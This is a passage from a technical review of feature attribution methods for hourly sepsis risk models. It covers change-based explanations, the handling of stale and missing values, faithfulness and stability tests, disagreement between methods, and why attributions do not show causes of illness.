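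*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) argues for explaining changes in risk because a sepsis risk of 40% is good news if it was 70% an hour ago and alarming if it was 10%. But a list of changes, like FIT, has nothing to show when the score stays high, even though the alert still needs a response. A display can show both by ranking features by their contribution to the current level of risk and printing the change alongside, as in the table.

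Subtracting one hour's attributions from the next works only for some methods. The same team, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, proved that it gives a complete explanation for methods such as integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, as long as the reference input stays fixed. For a model that reads a moving window, the differences fall into three parts:

- the contributions of the newest hours
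- changes in the contributions of hours that both windows share
- the loss of the oldest hours' contributions.

The last part can produce puzzling reasons. If a normal blood pressure reading 24 hours ago was contributing −0.04, the score rises by 0.04 when that hour leaves the window. "Blood pressure" could then appear as a reason for the rise, and a nurse who checked it would find nothing new.

DeepAISE's relevance scores don't add up to a fixed total, so their differences don't add up to the change in the risk score. Subtracting explanations works even less well for learned masks, such as those Dynamask produces. On intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, Kim and colleagues took the 50 cells that differed most between two Dynamask explanations, removed them one by one and added up the resulting shifts in the predicted change. The total was 0.14 on the test's scale, compared with 11.72 when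 they applied Dynamask directly to the change.

Kim and colleagues also tested their own method, SWING, on patient records and got better results than Rajkumar and colleagues found on simulated sensors. In the same kind of test on sepsis records, SWING scored 3.10 and integrated gradients 2.68. But the test may favour SWING, because Kim and colleagues replaced removed values with the patient's previous ones, and SWING also uses the patient's recent past as its reference.

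DeltaSHAP explains only the effect of the latest measurements, which it divides among the features measured at that step. It compares the current record with the same record in which the previous values are carried forward. If the new readings caused the entire 0.32 rise in the example, heart rate and respiratory rate would share all of it and surgery would get none. Staff could find every item on the list among the latest measurements. But the list cannot explain any part of a rise that comes from ageing data or a moving window.

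### How many features, and what to print beside them

A list with a fixed number of features is easy to read but may explain little of the score. If the top three features account for 0.20 of a 0.57 difference, the list leaves out most of the explanation. If the method's attributions add up to the full difference, the display can end with a line for "all other features", and that total should include negative contributions. A patient with contributions of +0.40 and −0.25 looks very different if staff see only the +0.40.

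According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the page for the sepsis system TREWS lists the names and values of the measurements in the model and puts a star beside the most important ones, without showing their rank. Omitting the rank is sensible when two contributions are as close as 0.19 and 0.17, since their order may mean nothing. The developers measured importance by replacing each value with the population average and recording how much the risk changed in either direction, so a star could mark a value that was lowering the risk.

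A downward arrow beside "platelets" could mean that the count fell or that it lowered the risk. A line such as "Platelets 90,000, down from 160,000 yesterday, raises risk" separates the measured value, its change and its effect on the score, and a nurse can check the first two in the record.

For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals about an early warning score. The doctors wanted to see the relative size and direction of each variable's effect, possibly in colour, on the same screen as current vital-sign trends and medications.

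Some displays come close to this. The sepsis platform with three-hour summaries draws trend curves and shows Shapley values for the prediction. AICare, a model for dialysis patients described in *Mortality prediction with adaptive feature importance recalibration for peritoneal dialysis patients*, plots each measurement over time with the predicted risk, using larger points for higher attention weights. Point size indicates when a result influenced the prediction, subject to the doubts about attention weights, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

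### Old and missing values

If the software repeats a 6 a.m. lactate of 4.1 in later hours, an attribution method may give most of the credit for the noon risk score to the noon copy. Kim and colleagues call this wrong and illustrate it with an invented patient whose risk rises from 80% to 85% in an hour when every value is a copy. The attribution may describe the model correctly, since the network received the copy, but presenting the copy to staff as a current result would be a mistake. The software can add the copies' attributions to those of the original test and display "Lactate 4.1, measured 6 hours ago".

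If a patient has never had a test, the software usually fills in the population average. When the reference input is the same average, integrated gradients and DeepAISE's relevance score both give that feature exactly zero, so a missing lactate test can't appear on the list, even if its result could change the score more than anything else. If the reference is a healthy adult instead, the filled-in average differs from the reference, and the list could name a test that nobody had done.

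Lactate's contribution then jumps when the first real result arrives, perhaps from zero to 0.15 in an hour. That puts lactate at the top of a change list, although the patient's level may have been high all day.

Developers can also give the model the time since each measurement as a feature, so it can learn to discount old results. But the model may instead use a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues point out that testing habits depend on each hospital's workflow, so a model that relies on them may do worse elsewhere.

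COMPOSER's first layer uses the age of a result only to shrink its value:

h = x × f(δ, α), with f(δ, α) = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α²δ/24)))

Here x is the standardised value, δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and h is what the rest of the network receives. Training sets a separate α for each variable, starting from 1. A larger α makes the value fade faster, which suits measurements that can change quickly. The weight f is 1 for a new result and approaches 0 as the result ages:

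| Hours since measurement | Weight if α = 1 | Weight if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0.54 | below 0.01 |
| 48 | 0.24 | below 0.01 |

The developers wanted to imitate clinicians, who rely more on recent results, so each result shrinks towards zero, the average in standardised data, as it ages. With α = 1, a creatinine two standard deviations above average enters the network as 1.08 a day later. A new result of 1.08 would produce the same input, so the display has to take the measured value and its time from the patient's record, not from the network.

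Attributions usually fade along with the values. Creatinine may move down the list during the day without kidney function improving, then return to the top when the laboratory reports the same level again. Reassuring results also fade, so the score can rise in an hour with no new data.

COMPOSER also withholds its score and labels the case "indeterminate" when a patient's data look too unlike the examples its developers selected from the training data. This can happen when many values are missing. COMPOSER withheld its score for about 20% of prediction windows in patients without sepsis and 8% in patients with sepsis.

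### Yadav and Subbian's comparison of 14 methods

Yadav and Subbian studied how attributions change from one time step to the next. Their model predicts circulatory failure within 12 hours, defined as a lactate above 2 mmol/L with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that acts on the heart or blood vessels. Each patient's record had values for 231 features every five minutes for seven days, which makes 2,016 time steps and 465,696 cells. The model was accurate, with an AUC of 0.97.

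They applied 14 attribution methods to two patients, both with complete records and more than one period of failure. Nine of the methods, including integrated gradients, versions of SHAP and several kinds of masking, produce a separate map of features and times for every prediction. For these, Yadav and Subbian compared two consecutive predictions during a period of failure and found three problems:

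- The maps differed sharply between predictions five minutes apart, although the patient's condition had probably changed little.
- Gradient and SHAP methods gave most of the credit to the current time step and left the earlier part of the map almost empty, so the maps did not show what had led up to the failure.
- Some masking methods gave credit to measurements taken after the prediction, so later data coloured the explanation of an earlier score.

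Developers also have no agreed way to combine the maps into one account of a patient's stay. They could average the maps or use a rolling window, but Yadav and Subbian found no clear reason to prefer either.

The other five methods gave a single map for the whole week. Temporal integrated gradients concentrated on one or two features and stayed nearly constant. FIT's values jumped between time steps. RETAIN's attention-based attributions were smooth but differed little between features, and they became large mainly after the failure began. Only the learned masks, Dynamask and ExtremalMask, changed smoothly and rose before the failure. Yadav and Subbian conclude that such masks are more reliable and consistent.

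The comparison doesn't establish this, because the researchers judged the maps by eye and two patients are too few to show how common the problems are. They also inferred instability from the patient's condition rather than the model's behaviour. If a new lactate result arrived between two predictions and the model reacted strongly, a faithful explanation would change sharply too. The emphasis on the current step may also be correct if the model relies mainly on the latest values.

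Yadav and Subbian also gave the learned masks an easier test. They compared explanations of two separate predictions for the nine other methods, but for the masks they compared neighbouring times within one explanation, which the software had fitted to the entire week. Later predictions therefore influenced which earlier measurements the mask kept, so the rise before the failure may partly reflect hindsight. On a ward, the software would have to fit a new mask after each set of readings, and they did not check whether consecutive masks agree.

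When measurements taken later get credit for an earlier risk score, the cause is probably narrower than the study suggests. Yadav and Subbian designed their model to ignore later data. If it does, removing a later measurement can't change an earlier score, so any such credit is a sign of a fault in the set-up. The problem doesn't arise in live use, because the later data don't exist yet.

Tests that remove cells and measure the effect give mixed support for masks. In Kim and colleagues' test on sepsis records, integrated gradients scored 2.68, Dynamask 1.69 and ExtremalMask 1.16, where higher is better. On MIMIC-III, ExtremalMask scored 16.66, integrated gradients 13.42 and Dynamask 11.72. Jang and colleagues found that ExtremalMask was among the best methods at identifying the important cells in one artificial dataset where those cells are known.

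ExtremalMask is also slow. In Kim and colleagues' test, it took about 65 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.08 seconds for integrated gradients. A single processor running ExtremalMask for one patient at a time would need about 18 hours to explain 1,000 scores.

Learned masks therefore look more useful for studying a completed stay than for hourly alerts. Yadav and Subbian present their work as a tool for developers debugging a model, not as a source of bedside explanations.

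### A stable list or a quick one

Staff will find it hard to use a list that reshuffles every hour for no visible reason. Averaging the attributions over several hours makes the list steadier but may hide a new problem. In the earlier example, if the contributions at 9:00 were the same as at 10:00, the three-hour averages at 11:00 would be 0.19 for surgery, 0.10 for heart rate and 0.07 for respiratory rate. Respiratory rate would rank third even though it did most to raise the score.

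These averages add up to 0.36, or 0.41 with the reference of 0.05. They explain the average score over three hours, not the 0.62 on the screen. Designers who want a smoother list should also smooth the score and accept later alerts. If the hourly score stayed at 0.62 and the threshold were 0.50, the averaged score would trigger an alert at noon instead of 11:00.

Smoothing also makes faulty readings harder to catch. Clinicians told Blythe and colleagues that isolated outliers, such as one very high respiratory rate, caused unnecessary alerts. An unsmoothed list would show respiratory rate near the top, and the nurse could count the patient's breaths again. A three-hour average might rank it below surgery and heart rate, making the error easier to miss.

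A gentler remedy would be for the software to keep two features in their existing order until one leads the other by a margin of, say, 0.03. Heart rate at 0.19 and respiratory rate at 0.17 would then stay in that order if they moved to 0.18 and 0.19 the next hour. The numbers would stay accurate, and a large change would still reorder the list immediately.

Keeping the old explanation until the score moves unexpectedly, as Rajkumar and colleagues do, is riskier on a ward. If heart rate's contribution falls by 0.10 while lactate's rises by 0.10, the score stays the same and the software may keep showing the old reasons.

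The right fix for unstable attributions depends on the cause. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) call an explanation method unreliable if it gives drastically different attributions for nearly identical patients. Developers can test for this by comparing two consecutive hours in which a patient's condition and risk score have barely changed. They can also explain the same hour twice. If the order of the features changes, as it can with TimeSHAP's random sampling, the method needs more samples, and smoothing over time would only hide the noise.

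Clinicians mainly want to see how a patient's condition has changed over time. Bakumenko and colleagues cite interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians wanted to see the change in the patient's state that had led to a prediction. Bakumenko and colleagues give the example of a decline in consciousness sustained over six hours, which is more informative to staff than the latest score on the Glasgow Coma Scale. A registrar in Brisbane said that "the trend is the biggest thing", because some patients always have a fast heart rate, while in others it is new and worrying.

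A change list compares only two moments, so it can't by itself distinguish a recent change from a long-standing value. A heart rate that jumped from 80 to 120 yesterday and stayed there has a change of zero today, just like one that has been 120 for years. To tell them apart, staff need the patient's usual value or a graph of the past few days beside the feature's name.

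## Testing whether the listed features drive the score

A feature list can be easy to read and still be wrong about the model. An attribution is faithful if it describes what the model computed. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which features a deep network used for a particular patient.

### Faithful lists and plausible lists

A doctor reviewing a list can judge only whether it is plausible (its features make sense as signs of illness), not whether it is faithful (its features drive the score). A list can have either quality without the other. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) explained a neural network that predicted deterioration on Australian hospital wards. One method ranked the number of recorded vital signs as the most important feature overall. This ranking could well be faithful,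 since nurses take more observations when they are worried, but most doctors would have found it less plausible than one that wrongly put oxygen level first.

The top features of the deep-learning model in *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (2021) fitted clinical assumptions well in one hospital database and less well in another. The model may have learned something strange from the second database, or the attributions may have been wrong, and medical knowledge alone isn't enough to tell which.

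Brankovic and colleagues' models predicted whether a patient would trigger a "red flag" alert within eight hours. The researchers also compared the top feature in each list with the vital sign that the hospital's system recorded as the trigger. The two matched in 48% to 73% of correct predictions, depending on the model and method. When the researchers left out patients whose top feature was administrative, such as length of stay, the figure was 75% to 80%.

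This is useful information about the patients, but it does not measure faithfulness. If a model correctly predicted a fall in oxygen from a rising breathing rate, a list with breathing rate at the top would be faithful but still count as a miss.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common test of faithfulness removes features from the input in the order listed and records the score after each step. If the list is faithful, the score should change a lot at first and only slightly later. An insertion test starts from a neutral record and restores the features in the same order.

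The three-feature toy model used earlier to explain DeepAISE's relevance score gave one patient a risk score of 0.401. Breathing rate ranked first, platelets second and temperature last. Setting them to their average values one after another, in that order, gives risk scores of 0.198, 0.119 and 0.119, with a mean of 0.145. The reverse order gives 0.401, 0.269 and 0.119, with a mean of 0.263. The degradation score is the difference between the means, 0.118. It would be negative if the list had the features in the wrong order.

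Fan and colleagues used a related pair of measures on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of MIMIC-III. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the features a method ranks as important, and sufficiency is the drop after removing the rest. A good list has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Across nine combinations of model and task, integrated gradients and SHAP scored better than random lists in all nine. LIME and DeepLIFT, two other popular methods, each scored worse than random lists in three of the nine. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for slightly altered copies of the patient's data. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network layer by layer.

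Methods designed for time series do not necessarily identify influential inputs better than general methods do. In one of Yeo and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-III, removing the top-ranked inputs lowered the prediction by an average of 0.051 for integrated gradients, a general method, compared with 0.016 for Dynamask, 0.011 for TimeSHAP and 0.002 for FIT, which were all designed for time series.

A method can pass deletion and insertion tests on average and still give poor lists for some patients. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports both tests on 30 sales records. The attributions clearly beat random order on average, but in the deletion test the spread between records was about as large as the average effect.

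Averages can also hide differences between kinds of prediction. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) describes attribution methods whose evaluation scores depend on which class the model predicted. In sepsis data, about 98% of hourly windows are negative, so an average over all windows mostly describes lists that no nurse will see. Developers should therefore report results for alerts separately.

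The result of a masking test also depends on what it measures. DeepAISE's test measured the fall in AUC, which depends on whether patients developed sepsis. Jang and colleagues object that such measures shift attention from the model to the data. If a model relies on a misleading feature, removing it can raise the AUC, so a list that correctly included the feature would look wrong. Measuring the change in the risk score avoids this problem.

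### Masked records that resemble no real patient

A test that removes a value has to put another in its place. Suppose a patient's heart rate has been 130 all night, and the test replaces one hour's value with the average of 85. The record now shows a sudden drop and recovery that may not appear in any patient's record in the training data. If the risk score changes, the model may be reacting to the sudden drop rather than the loss of the fast heart rate. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) warn in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* that a fall in accuracy after masking may come from such unfamiliar data.

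Hooker and colleagues proposed one remedy, retraining the model on masked data so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses a version of this for time series. The researchers kept only the top-ranked time points in both the training and test data, retrained four kinds of network and averaged their accuracy. If the ranking is good, a few time points should be enough for accurate predictions.

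But the retrained networks are different models, so retraining shows which features carry information about the outcome, not which ones the original model used. Suppose the original model used mean blood pressure and the list wrongly gave systolic pressure instead. The two are closely related, so a new model could predict almost as well from systolic pressure, and the test would miss the error.

The other remedy keeps the original model and fills the gaps with realistic values from a generative model. *GRAIL* (2026) applies this to several kinds of time series, including heart tracings. It measures faithfulness as the rank correlation between a segment's attribution and the model's response when the generator replaces that segment. GRAIL's attributions scored 0.83 out of 1 on one set of heart tracings and beat 12 other methods on every dataset. But they had an advantage, because GRAIL calculates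 them with the same kind of replacement that the test uses.

A good generator can also make an important feature look unimportant. If it can reconstruct systolic pressure from mean pressure, replacing the systolic value will hardly change the record, so the risk score will stay the same even if the model relies heavily on systolic pressure.

### The Ismail benchmark

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making artificial data in which they know where the signal is. Ismail and colleagues built 70 such datasets. Most records had 50 features and 50 time steps of random variation. In chosen cells, they added a constant for one class and subtracted it for the other. These informative cells made up more than 35% of the record in some datasets and less than 5% in others.

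They trained recurrent networks, temporal convolutional networks and transformers, and kept only those with accuracy above 95%. They then applied ten attribution methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and several forms of SHAP and masking. Because the data were artificial, they could replace masked values with new draws from the random process that had generated the data, so the masked records still resembled the training data.

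The attribution methods often found the right time step but not the right feature, tending to give high attributions to nearly every feature at a time when only one mattered. For the LSTM, which resembles DeepAISE's GRU, masking the top-ranked cells had no clearly greater effect than masking random ones. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did.

This error would be damaging in a sepsis alert. A method could correctly identify 3 a.m. as the critical hour but list heart rate when the model had responded to blood pressure. Ismail and colleagues did not test gradient times input, the method behind DeepAISE's list, so their results give a reason to test it but don't prove that it fails.

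They suggested a correction called temporal saliency rescaling. The software masks each time step in turn and adds up how much all the attributions change. For the steps with the largest changes, it does the same with each feature, then multiplies the two results:

importance of feature i at time t = change from masking time t × change from masking feature i

The correction raised a combined measure of precision and recall for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that are informative, and recall is the share of informative cells that the method highlights. The correction requires many extra runs, and it may not help with real patients. In Yeo and colleagues' MIMIC-III test, the correction scored 0.051, the same as integrated gradients.

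Tests on artificial data can underrate a faithful method, because the model may use only some of the cells that researchers know carry the signal. If ten features each predict the outcome and the network uses three, a method that lists only those three will seem to have missed seven.

A later benchmark suggests that this gap between the signal in the data and what the model uses matters in practice. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid a simple pattern, such as a pulse or a gradual rise, in records of one noisy variable. The pattern was stronger or longer in one class than in the other. They scored three attribution methods by whether the methods located the pattern and by the degradation score. The two scores were only weakly correlated and often differed on which class had the better attributions.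 A method that does well on one test may therefore not do well on the other.

### Randomising the model's weights

A faithful attribution has to depend on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculated the explanation after each step. Second, they trained a new model to memorise shuffled training labels and compared its explanations with the original ones. If an explanation hardly changes in either test, it cannot be describing what the model learned.

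Plain gradients changed substantially, as they should, when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, randomisation scrambled the signs almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible even after many layers had been randomised.

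The outline survived because both methods multiply by the input. The same thing can happen with DeepAISE's relevance score. Suppose the weights are random, so that every feature's gradient is a random draw from the same bell curve. About 89% of the time, a feature three standard deviations from average will still have a larger relevance score, ignoring the sign, than a feature half a standard deviation from average. An untrained model could therefore list the patient's most abnormal measurements, and a doctor might find that list convincing.

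Developers of a sepsis model could run this check in an afternoon, but passing it proves little. A method that ranked the features in exactly the wrong order would also pass, because its ranking would change when the weights changed. The result can also depend on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when tested on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label.

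### Repeating the explanation after a small change

Another check is to change an input by less than its measurement error, such as by adding one beat per minute to the heart rate, and see whether the list changes. If the list changes while the risk score stays almost the same, staff cannot rely on the order of the features. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately alter an input to change the explanation without changing the prediction.

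Developers can also retrain the model and compare the lists. Brankovic and colleagues trained a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees five times each and explained them with SHAP. For the ward patients, the direction of a feature's contribution agreed 99% of the time for the top feature, 86% for the top five, and 58% for all features. The direction of a minor feature's contribution therefore agreed only slightly more often than it would by chance.

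*NVExplain* (2026) argues that stability and faithfulness are separate properties. A program that printed "heart rate, lactate, breathing rate" for every patient would be perfectly stable, even though its list would ignore how each score was computed. A faithful list may change sharply from one prediction to the next, so the jumps that Yadav and Subbian found between predictions five minutes apart do not prove a method wrong.

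Faithfulness and stability can conflict when features are closely related. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (always placing one feature above the other). Suppose two training runs produce equally accurate models, one relying on systolic pressure and the other on mean pressure. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, so it can't be stable. A display can avoid the conflict by treating the features as tied or merging them into a single "blood pressure" line.

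### When two methods give different lists

Two attribution methods often give different top features for the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had encountered such disagreements. In 86% of the answers to a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, respondents either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

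Krishna and colleagues proposed several measures of agreement. Suppose two methods give these top five features for one patient, with a sign showing whether each raised or lowered the score:

- Method A: breathing rate (+), lactate (+), heart rate (+), platelets (−), age (+)
- Method B: lactate (+), breathing rate (+), heart rate (−), temperature (+), age (+)

| Measure | Share of the five features that | Result |
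|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | appear in both lists | 0.8 |
| Sign agreement | appear in both with the same sign | 0.6 |
| Rank agreement | appear in both at the same position | 0.4 |
| Signed rank agreement | appear in both with the same sign and position | 0.2 |

Two other measures compare how the methods order a larger set of features. Rank correlation ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

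In clinical data, agreement between explanation methods falls quickly after the first feature. On the Australian ward data, all the methods that Brankovic and colleagues compared ranked the same feature first for 84% of patients. They had the same top two, in any order, for 20%, and the same top three for less than 3%. For a model predicting readmission to hospital, the figures were 55% for the top feature and less than 1% for the top two. Some of this disagreement came from the models, because the comparison included explanations of both a neural network and decision trees, which may have used different features.

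*Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* reports an average overlap of 0.239 between SHAP and LIME for models that detect epileptic seizures in brain-wave recordings. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so two lists of ten would share about four. The paper presents this as a sign that the features are stable, but an overlap this low is weak evidence of stability.

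In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed clinicians using the example of a correct deterioration alert for which two methods each listed three reasons. The first method's top reason was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, and none of the second method's reasons matched it.

Two methods can produce different lists without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to calculate the same quantity. Lists based on different reference inputs, for example, should differ. Before blaming a method, developers should check that both explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and use the same reference input.

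*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that different methods give similar explanations of it. This could spare staff some confusion, but agreement between two lists doesn't show that they are right, because two methods with the same fault can make the same mistake.

### Would the score fall if lactate fell?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many attributions cannot support the conclusion that a lower lactate would give a lower score, though a clinician who sees lactate at the top of a list may reasonably assume it. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete again means that the attributions add up to the difference from the reference score, and linear means that, if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.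 Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose a model's only feature is lactate. The reference lactate is 1, with a score of 0.10, and the patient's lactate is 4, with a score of 0.40. Any complete method must give lactate an attribution of +0.30. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.40. In model B, it rises to 0.50 at a lactate of 3, then falls to 0.40 at 4. If the patient's lactate fell to 3.5, the score would drop to 0.35 in model A but rise to 0.45 in model B. The attribution is the same in both, so the clinician can't tell from it whether the score would drop or rise.

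The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any attribution and any behaviour of the score near the patient's value, there is a model that produces both. A rule that uses only the attribution therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing at whether the score would rise or fall, or whether it would change at all. So an attribution of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect on the score.

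The result requires that the feature can vary around the patient's value and that the reference input includes values outside the range in question. The model must also come from a family flexible enough for the slope to change between the reference and the patient, as ordinary neural networks are. The result doesn't apply to purely linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere.

This describes the worst case, and a trained sepsis model might behave more simply. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets (five tabular and three image) and varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets. None of the datasets contained hospital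 time series, so the size of the problem for sepsis models is unknown.

Gradients have an advantage here because they measure the slope at the patient's own value, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they are reliable for small enough changes. DeepAISE's relevance score preserves some of the gradient's information. If a patient's lactate is above average and its relevance score is positive, the gradient must also be positive, so a slightly lower lactate would lower the risk score. Integrated gradients is better at dividing up the whole score but does not guarantee this. The slope at a lactate of 4 may still be a poor guide to a change as large as a fall to 1.5.

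The most direct response to the theorem is to test the model itself. The software can run the model with lactate values of 3.5, 3, 2 and 1.5 and show the resulting scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, assuming a limit on how steeply its score can change. In their example, the test looks for a 1% change in output after a 5% change in the inputs. Varying ten features together then takes roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of success, while their formula gives about five runs for a single feature.

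Hourly records make this test ambiguous. If the last lactate result is six hours old, the model has received six or more copies of it. Lowering only the latest copy creates a sudden drop that no laboratory reported, while lowering all of them describes a patient whose original result was different. Blood acidity usually changes with lactate as well. Holding acidity fixed isolates lactate's effect on the score but may create an unrealistic patient, while letting acidity change gives the combined effect of both. Developers have to choose one version and tell staff which values they changed to calculate the displayed score.

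## What a feature list cannot tell a clinician

If an attribution method passed every test in the previous section, staff could trust its feature list to show exactly which inputs moved the risk score. They still could not learn from the list whether the patient has an infection, how certain the score is or what to do next.

### Causes of the score and causes of the illness

The "top causes" that DeepAISE's developers write about are causes of the risk score, so changing one of these inputs changes the score. But changing the same thing in the patient may not affect the patient's risk.

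Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a serious infection. Seventy of those 100 have a fever, and so do 90 of the other 900. A model that uses only temperature will learn a risk of 70/160, or 44%, for patients with a fever and 30/840, or about 4%, for patients without one. Temperature will top the feature list for every patient with a fever, and the list will accurately show what the model used.

Staff then give paracetamol to all 160 feverish patients, and every temperature returns to normal. The model now scores all 1,000 patients at 4% and the alerts stop, but 100 patients still have an infection. Among the 160 who took the drug, the risk is still 44%. Statisticians use different notation for the two situations:

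P(infection | temperature normal) = 4%

P(infection | do(temperature normal)) = 10%

The first line describes patients who had a normal temperature when staff measured it. The "do" in the second line means someone made the temperature normal. A model trained on ordinary hospital records estimates the first quantity, and an attribution divides that estimate among the features.

More inputs can reduce the error. DeepAISE's memory may retain last night's fever, and a model that receives drug records could learn that a normal temperature after paracetamol is less reassuring. Even then, temperature would not be a cause of the infection. Raising low blood pressure, by contrast, can protect the organs even though it doesn't treat the infection. Fever and low blood pressure could have identical attributions, so staff need medical knowledge to tell which is worth treating.

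*Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British research hub CHAI, warns against interpreting SHAP and LIME attributions causally. It adds that some other methods do identify causes, meaning features sufficient to make the model reach its decision, but these are still causes inside the model. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they also concede that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal.

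In the DeepAISE preprint, Shashikumar and colleagues needed separate networks to estimate how outcomes would change if patients received antibiotics earlier. One network estimated how likely each patient was to get antibiotics in each of four time intervals, given the patient's condition beforehand. Another estimated the outcome from that likelihood and the timing. They concluded that giving antibiotics in response to a prediction six hours before Sepsis-3 onset would have improved outcomes (neither dying nor moving to a hospice) by 8.2%. This estimate is reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both when doctors gave antibiotics and whether patients survived. The relevance scores involve no such analysis, so they cannot support a causal conclusion about any feature on the list.

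### When the score follows the doctors' suspicions

Hospital records describe what staff did as well as the patient's condition, so a model can learn to associate ordering a test with higher risk. "Lactate test ordered" would then be a faithful entry on the feature list, but it would only reflect the doctor's own suspicion.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well a model can perform using such information. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using patients' demographic details, information available at admission and the items charged on the first day. The charges showed that someone had ordered a troponin test or a chest X-ray, but not the result. The table compares these models with published models that used full medical records.

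| Outcome | AUC with charges, no results | AUC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The two sets of models came from different hospitals, and none was built to predict sepsis. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the full-record models relied on doctors' actions, because a patient's condition and treatment carry much of the same information. The results still set a standard. If developers claim that a model gives doctors new information, it should clearly beat a model that uses only data on what the doctors have done.

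Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this directly for sepsis in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They studied the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used American records system and calculates a score every 20 minutes. Their data covered 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

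They then calculated the model's accuracy using scores from three periods. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders.

| Scores included | Epic AUC | Epic sensitivity | Epic positive predictive value | AUC without orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
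| Before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

Before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis, the Epic model's positive predictive value was 5%, about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random.

Reliance on clinicians' orders explains only part of the fall. Between the last two rows, the AUC of the comparison model, which received no orders, fell by 0.09, while Epic's fell by 0.15. Both models had less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score, which may have made the Epic model look worse. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had more chances to reach a high score. That could help explain an AUC below 0.5. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson responded that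 other organisations had reported benefits to patients from the same model in different workflows.

The Epic model is a form of logistic regression, so anyone with its weights could calculate each feature's contribution exactly. A readable model can therefore have the same problem as a deep network. Kamran and colleagues suspect that including antibiotics as a feature contributed to the Epic model's poor results.

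A doctor risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis and orders a lactate test. The order raises the risk score and triggers an alert. If alerts are four times as common in patients with sepsis as in others, the doctor might treat this one as independent evidence and raise the estimate to 63%. But the alert came from the doctor's own order, so the estimate should stay at 30%.

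Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test, gets a normal result and rules out the condition, while the model still gives a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to find out what the model has detected.

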